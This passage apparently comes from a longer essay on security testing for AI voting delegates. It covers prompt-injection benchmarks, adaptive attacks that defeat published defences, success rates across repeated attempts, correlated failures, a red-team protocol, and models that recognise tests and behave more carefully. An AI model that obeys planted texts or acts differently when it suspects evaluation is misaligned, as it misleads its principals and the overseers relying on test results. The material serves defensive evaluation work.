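AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks with tasks that an attacker wants done. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 such pairs and lists three measures: how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often it completes the attacker's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes for the result, such as whether money moved, which is the right way to detect unauthorised actions. Because the pairs reuse the same tasks, they provide less evidence than 949 independent trials would.

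The 2026 successors are harder. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, which has longer tasks that require the agent to revise its plan. Some of its outside texts contain helpful instructions, so an agent that ignores everything it reads would do badly. AgentDyn comes closest to testing responsiveness, but it tests which instructions an agent follows rather than which evidence it believes. AutoDojo shows why false alarms matter. Fixed attacks on an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time. A filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

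Tests of misleading evidence are closer to a delegate's work. The table compares AgentDojo with three such tests: MisKnow-Agent (Zhu and colleagues), the agenda-seeding test (Luo and colleagues) and the consensus-statement test (Gudiño and colleagues).

| What a delegate needs | AgentDojo | MisKnow-Agent | Agenda-seeding test | Consensus-statement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match on clean sources | Tasks completed | No | Best product chosen | Agreement with the group's majority |
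| Flip rate | No | Partly: false conclusions endorsed | Partly: attacker's product chosen | Yes, without subtracting normal variation |
| Responsiveness | No | No | No | No |
| Unauthorised actions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Effects in later sessions | No | No | No | No |
| False alarms | Indirectly, through lost tasks | No | Clean runs without a top pick | Genuine opinions flagged |

An authority could use AgentDojo's approach to test for unauthorised actions, and adapt MisKnow-Agent's method of producing false documents to cover ballot measures. MemoryDojo tracks planted instructions across later tasks, but not their effect on votes. None of these tests records a real principal's vote before and after new evidence, so the authority would have to collect the responsiveness cases itself.

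## Testing against attackers who know the defence

A delegate that does well in paired runs has resisted only texts written before the test, but a campaign would write its texts afterwards. It could install the delegate's app, enter a mandate like those of the voters it wants to reach, and revise a leaflet until the delegate's vote changed. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, because the attacker knows the defence and refines the attack against it.

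Testing with a fixed set of attacks overstates security. The attack texts worked on the models available when researchers collected them, but developers have since trained newer models on such texts and built filters to catch them. A real attacker would also rewrite any text that failed, which a fixed set doesn't test.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get forbidden help from a model). Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two defences that rely on how the prompt is worded let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of the adapted ones. The researchers also held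 a contest with more than 500 participants, who broke every scenario they were given, while the fixed attacks broke none.

The results can't be used to rank the defences, because each was tested on the benchmark its own authors had used. The attackers also had a lot of computing power. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence would break, not how much effort breaking it would take, and for a delegate that effort matters. Few campaigns would spend weeks on a water board election. Still, Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers no real security if it can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware, which seems right when a $300 million bond is at stake.

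Human experts still found attacks that automated methods missed, so a test needs both. Automated methods have since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models, partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the usual robustness tests.

### A defence that held against one adaptive attack

All twelve defences work on the model or the text it reads. Progent instead checks each tool call against a list of rules. It should be harder to beat because ordinary code enforces those rules, and persuasive text can't make that code ignore them. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on some of AgentDojo's tasks, using an agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. They tried the benchmark's standard attack, then their own attack on the language model that drafts Progent's rules. The table shows average attack success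 over three runs.

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers tried only one attack template, and it may have been weak. They suspect that the wording meant to mislead the rule-drafting model also made the agent less likely to follow the planted instructions. The office tasks lower every average without testing the defence, since the small model didn't follow the planted instructions even without a defence. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

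Narisetty and colleagues did not try an attack that uses only permitted actions, but they name it as the next experiment. Changing a delegate's vote from no to yes would be such an attack. Luo and colleagues ran the closest adaptive test of judgment manipulation when they attacked their own defence against agenda seeding. The defence labels claims by their source, and an attacker could get round it by spreading the bait over several websites.

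### What repeated attempts do

Attackers can also try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the tasks were coding work, so the rates might differ for political research.

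If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 4.7%, this predicts about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, well above the published figure for 100.

| Attempts | Published rate | Same chance in every case | Some cases never break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
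| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that some cases are much harder than others. The last column shows the results expected if each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the cases and no chance on the other 37%. Under that assumption, 100 attempts break nearly all of the 63%, so further attempts add very little. This model fits well, but it has two adjustable numbers and only three results to match. A better attacker might also break some of the 37%.

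A low average can therefore hide some measures on which an attacker who keeps trying almost always succeeds, so testers should report results for each measure separately. The success rate over many attempts is also the relevant one for a delegate, because a campaign can test many versions of a text on its own copy of the app and publish only the one that worked.

### The newest published figures

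The Opus 4.5 rates date from late 2025, and newer models do better on most tests. The 2026 figures below for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figures for OpenAI's model come from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
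|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Same | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
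| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% |

Opus 4.6 never failed in one setting and failed most of the time in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting injection while coding, using a computer and browsing. Even so, no failures in 129 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, but its failure rate was hundreds of times higher for indirect injections, the kind delegates mostly face.

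Outside testers have provided some evidence about Google's Gemini 4 models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office work from the security company PromptArmor, describes itself as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resists most existing tests, but a persistent attacker still succeeded. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

None of these tests measured votes or covered judgment manipulation by false claims alone.

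### A million delegates on one model

Suppose a million delegates each have a 1% chance of casting the wrong vote. If they fail independently, about 10,000 votes will be wrong, and the total will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300. If they all run on one model and have similar mandates, they may fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that no votes are wrong and a 1% chance that all million are. The expected number of wrong votes is still 10,000, but a million wrong votes at once could decide almost any election.

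Even a weak link between failures has a large effect. With N delegates, a failure rate of p and a correlation of ρ between any two delegates' failures, the variance of the number of wrong votes is

Var = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With ρ at zero, the standard deviation is about 100 votes. With ρ at only 0.01, it is about 10,000.

A single pass mark for all delegates therefore makes little sense. Let M be the winner's margin in votes, V the number of delegate votes for the winning side that one attack could reach, and f the share of those votes that it turns. Each turned vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser, so the margin shrinks by 2fV. The result survives if

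2fV < M, or equivalently f < M / 2V

If the attack only makes delegates abstain, the margin shrinks half as much, so the limit is M / V. The table applies the first rule to an election with four million votes.

| Exposed votes (V) | Margin of 40,000 (1 point) | Margin of 4,000 (0.1 point) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Safe even if every vote turns | Below 20% |
| 100,000 | Below 20% | Below 2% |
| 1,000,000 | Below 2% | Below 0.2% |

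Here f is the flip rate of the attacker's best text. An average across texts would be misleading, because an average of 1% over 100 texts could mean that one text flips every vote and the other 99 flip none. To show that a particular text flips fewer than 0.2% of votes, testers would need to try it on about 1,500 different mandates and see no flips.

Nobody knows the margin in advance, so an election authority has to decide how close a result it wants to protect. Instead of limiting the flip rate, it could limit how many votes one model casts, which doesn't depend on any test being right. If the margin is M and the model casts fewer than M/2 votes, the result stays the same even if an attacker flips all of them. For a margin of 40,000, the model would have to cast fewer than 20,000 votes.

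### Whether to require different models

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall worries about this kind of concentration. ISS and Glass Lewis hold over 90% of the market for proxy advice, and he cites research suggesting an ISS recommendation might swing votes by 20 percentage points. He imagines three AI systems controlling 80% of proxy votes in five years, so a company or activist would have only three models to study. He wants AI companies to offer ideologically diverse models so users can choose one that reflects their values.

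Using different models limits how many votes one flaw can affect. If five models each cast 200,000 votes, a hostile text that works on only one of them exposes 200,000 votes instead of a million, so the permitted flip rate is five times higher.

But different models can share weaknesses, as the ones in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did. Using a variety of models can also bring in weaker ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a November 2026 contest, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Suppose the attacker's best text flips 0.5% of votes on four of the five models and 30% on the fifth. The attacker would gain 64,000 votes, compared with 5,000 if everyone used one of the stronger models.

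Ideological variety also creates a problem if conservatives mostly use one model and progressives another, because a text that manipulates only the conservatives' model takes votes from one side. Hall's proposal may be good for representation, but it isn't a security measure.

Limiting the votes that each model may cast is better than requiring a certain number of models. The limit restricts the damage from a flaw in one model equally well, and the authority can still exclude any model that fails its tests. When an attack text works on one model, testers should also try it on the others. If most of the texts that work on one model also work on another, the authority should count the two as one model.

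### A red-team protocol

A red team is a group that attacks a system with its operator's permission. A red team's report is only useful if readers know what the team knew, what resources it had and when it stopped.

The team should know everything about the delegate that a determined attacker could learn, including its design, standing instructions, filters and model. The team should have typical mandates to practise on, but no real principal's mandate and no signing keys. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the design, a principle they take from cryptography. They distinguish attackers who can see inside the model from those who can see only its answers. A campaign with the app can see the answers, and it can also see inside the model if the operator uses one with public weights. Luo and colleagues ask researchers to state both what the attacker knows and what it can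 do, because success rates aren't comparable otherwise. The team should control the search service in at least one round of testing.

The budget for test attacks should reflect what a campaign could afford. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. For injection attacks on a delegate, the team should likewise report how much it spent, along with its success rate after one, ten, 100 and 1,000 attempts. If the rate is still rising at 1,000 attempts, the final figure should not be treated as the maximum.

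Public contests are one way to recruit attackers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the new contest has $300,000 in prizes. In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 people had any success. A team of three people picked at random from that contest would have had about a 40% chance of including nobody who succeeded. A small team may therefore find no weaknesses because it lacks the right people, even if the defence has some.

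Model developers can take part in public attack competitions without controlling how the results are judged. A report on one large competition in indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British governments' AI testing bodies. When a political AI agent is tested this way, someone with no stake in the model should score the results.

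The team should agree on a stopping rule before it starts, such as stopping when the budget runs out or when it confirms a text whose flip rate exceeds the pass mark. It should confirm each text on fresh mandates, because a search through many texts will probably find some that seem to work only by chance. Suppose a delegate's vote differs between identical runs 4% of the time, and the team tries 1,000 harmless texts on 20 mandates each. About seven of the texts will appear to change four or more votes.

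The operator should have the delegate retested after every change to the model, and after changes to its instructions, filters or search service. Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, then published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. At that pace, a yearly certificate could easily describe a model that the operator had stopped using. Attack texts that worked in earlier tests are a quick first check, but they are a fixed set, so the team also needs time to write new ones against the changed delegate.

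The team should report a working attack at once to the operator and to any other operator using the same model. If nobody can fix the flaw before the vote, the affected delegates should go back to giving advice, with a warning about the type of false claim involved. After the vote, the team should publish its success rates, costs and methods. It can hold back attack texts that still work, and keep some test cases private so that developers don't train on them, as Gray Swan does with its benchmark questions.

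### Models that recognise tests

A delegate may also pass because its model notices that it is in a test and behaves more carefully. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of its automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a case counted only if the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice.

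cheema's complaint is that the system card doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic has acknowledged uncertainty about how common it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists the possibility that awareness is more widespread than the company believes. The audits covered general behaviour, so the rate in tests of a political delegate could be higher or lower.

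Suppose a delegate passes all of 300 independent trials, but recognises 43% of them as tests and never fails the ones it recognises. Only the other 171 trials measure its ordinary behaviour, so its highest plausible failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%. If it recognises 95% of the trials, only 15 remain and that rate rises to about 18%. If it recognises all of them, the result provides no evidence about how it will behave in real votes.

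A delegate that detects a hidden order and ignores it is working correctly, provided it would do the same in a real election. But it may be recognising the test rather than the attack, using clues that only a test contains, such as an invented town, a ballot portal with an odd address or a web with no news after a certain date.

To check whether the delegate behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers can run the same attacks twice, once with a statement that the session is a test and once without. Different results show that it does. Matching results are weaker evidence that it does not, because the delegate may have recognised both runs as tests. Where the developer can read the model's internal states, testers should report flip rates separately for runs with and without signs of recognition.

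A trial in the live service would be more convincing. Some principals would agree to let their delegates research a real upcoming measure through the ordinary app, while the testers' software added attack texts to the pages before they reached the delegates. The delegates would draft votes but not cast them. Afterwards, the testers would discard the drafts, delete anything the delegates had saved to memory, and tell the principals what they had added. If the flip rate were clearly higher than in the closed copy of the web, the authority should use the live figure and withdraw any pass that depended on the lower one.
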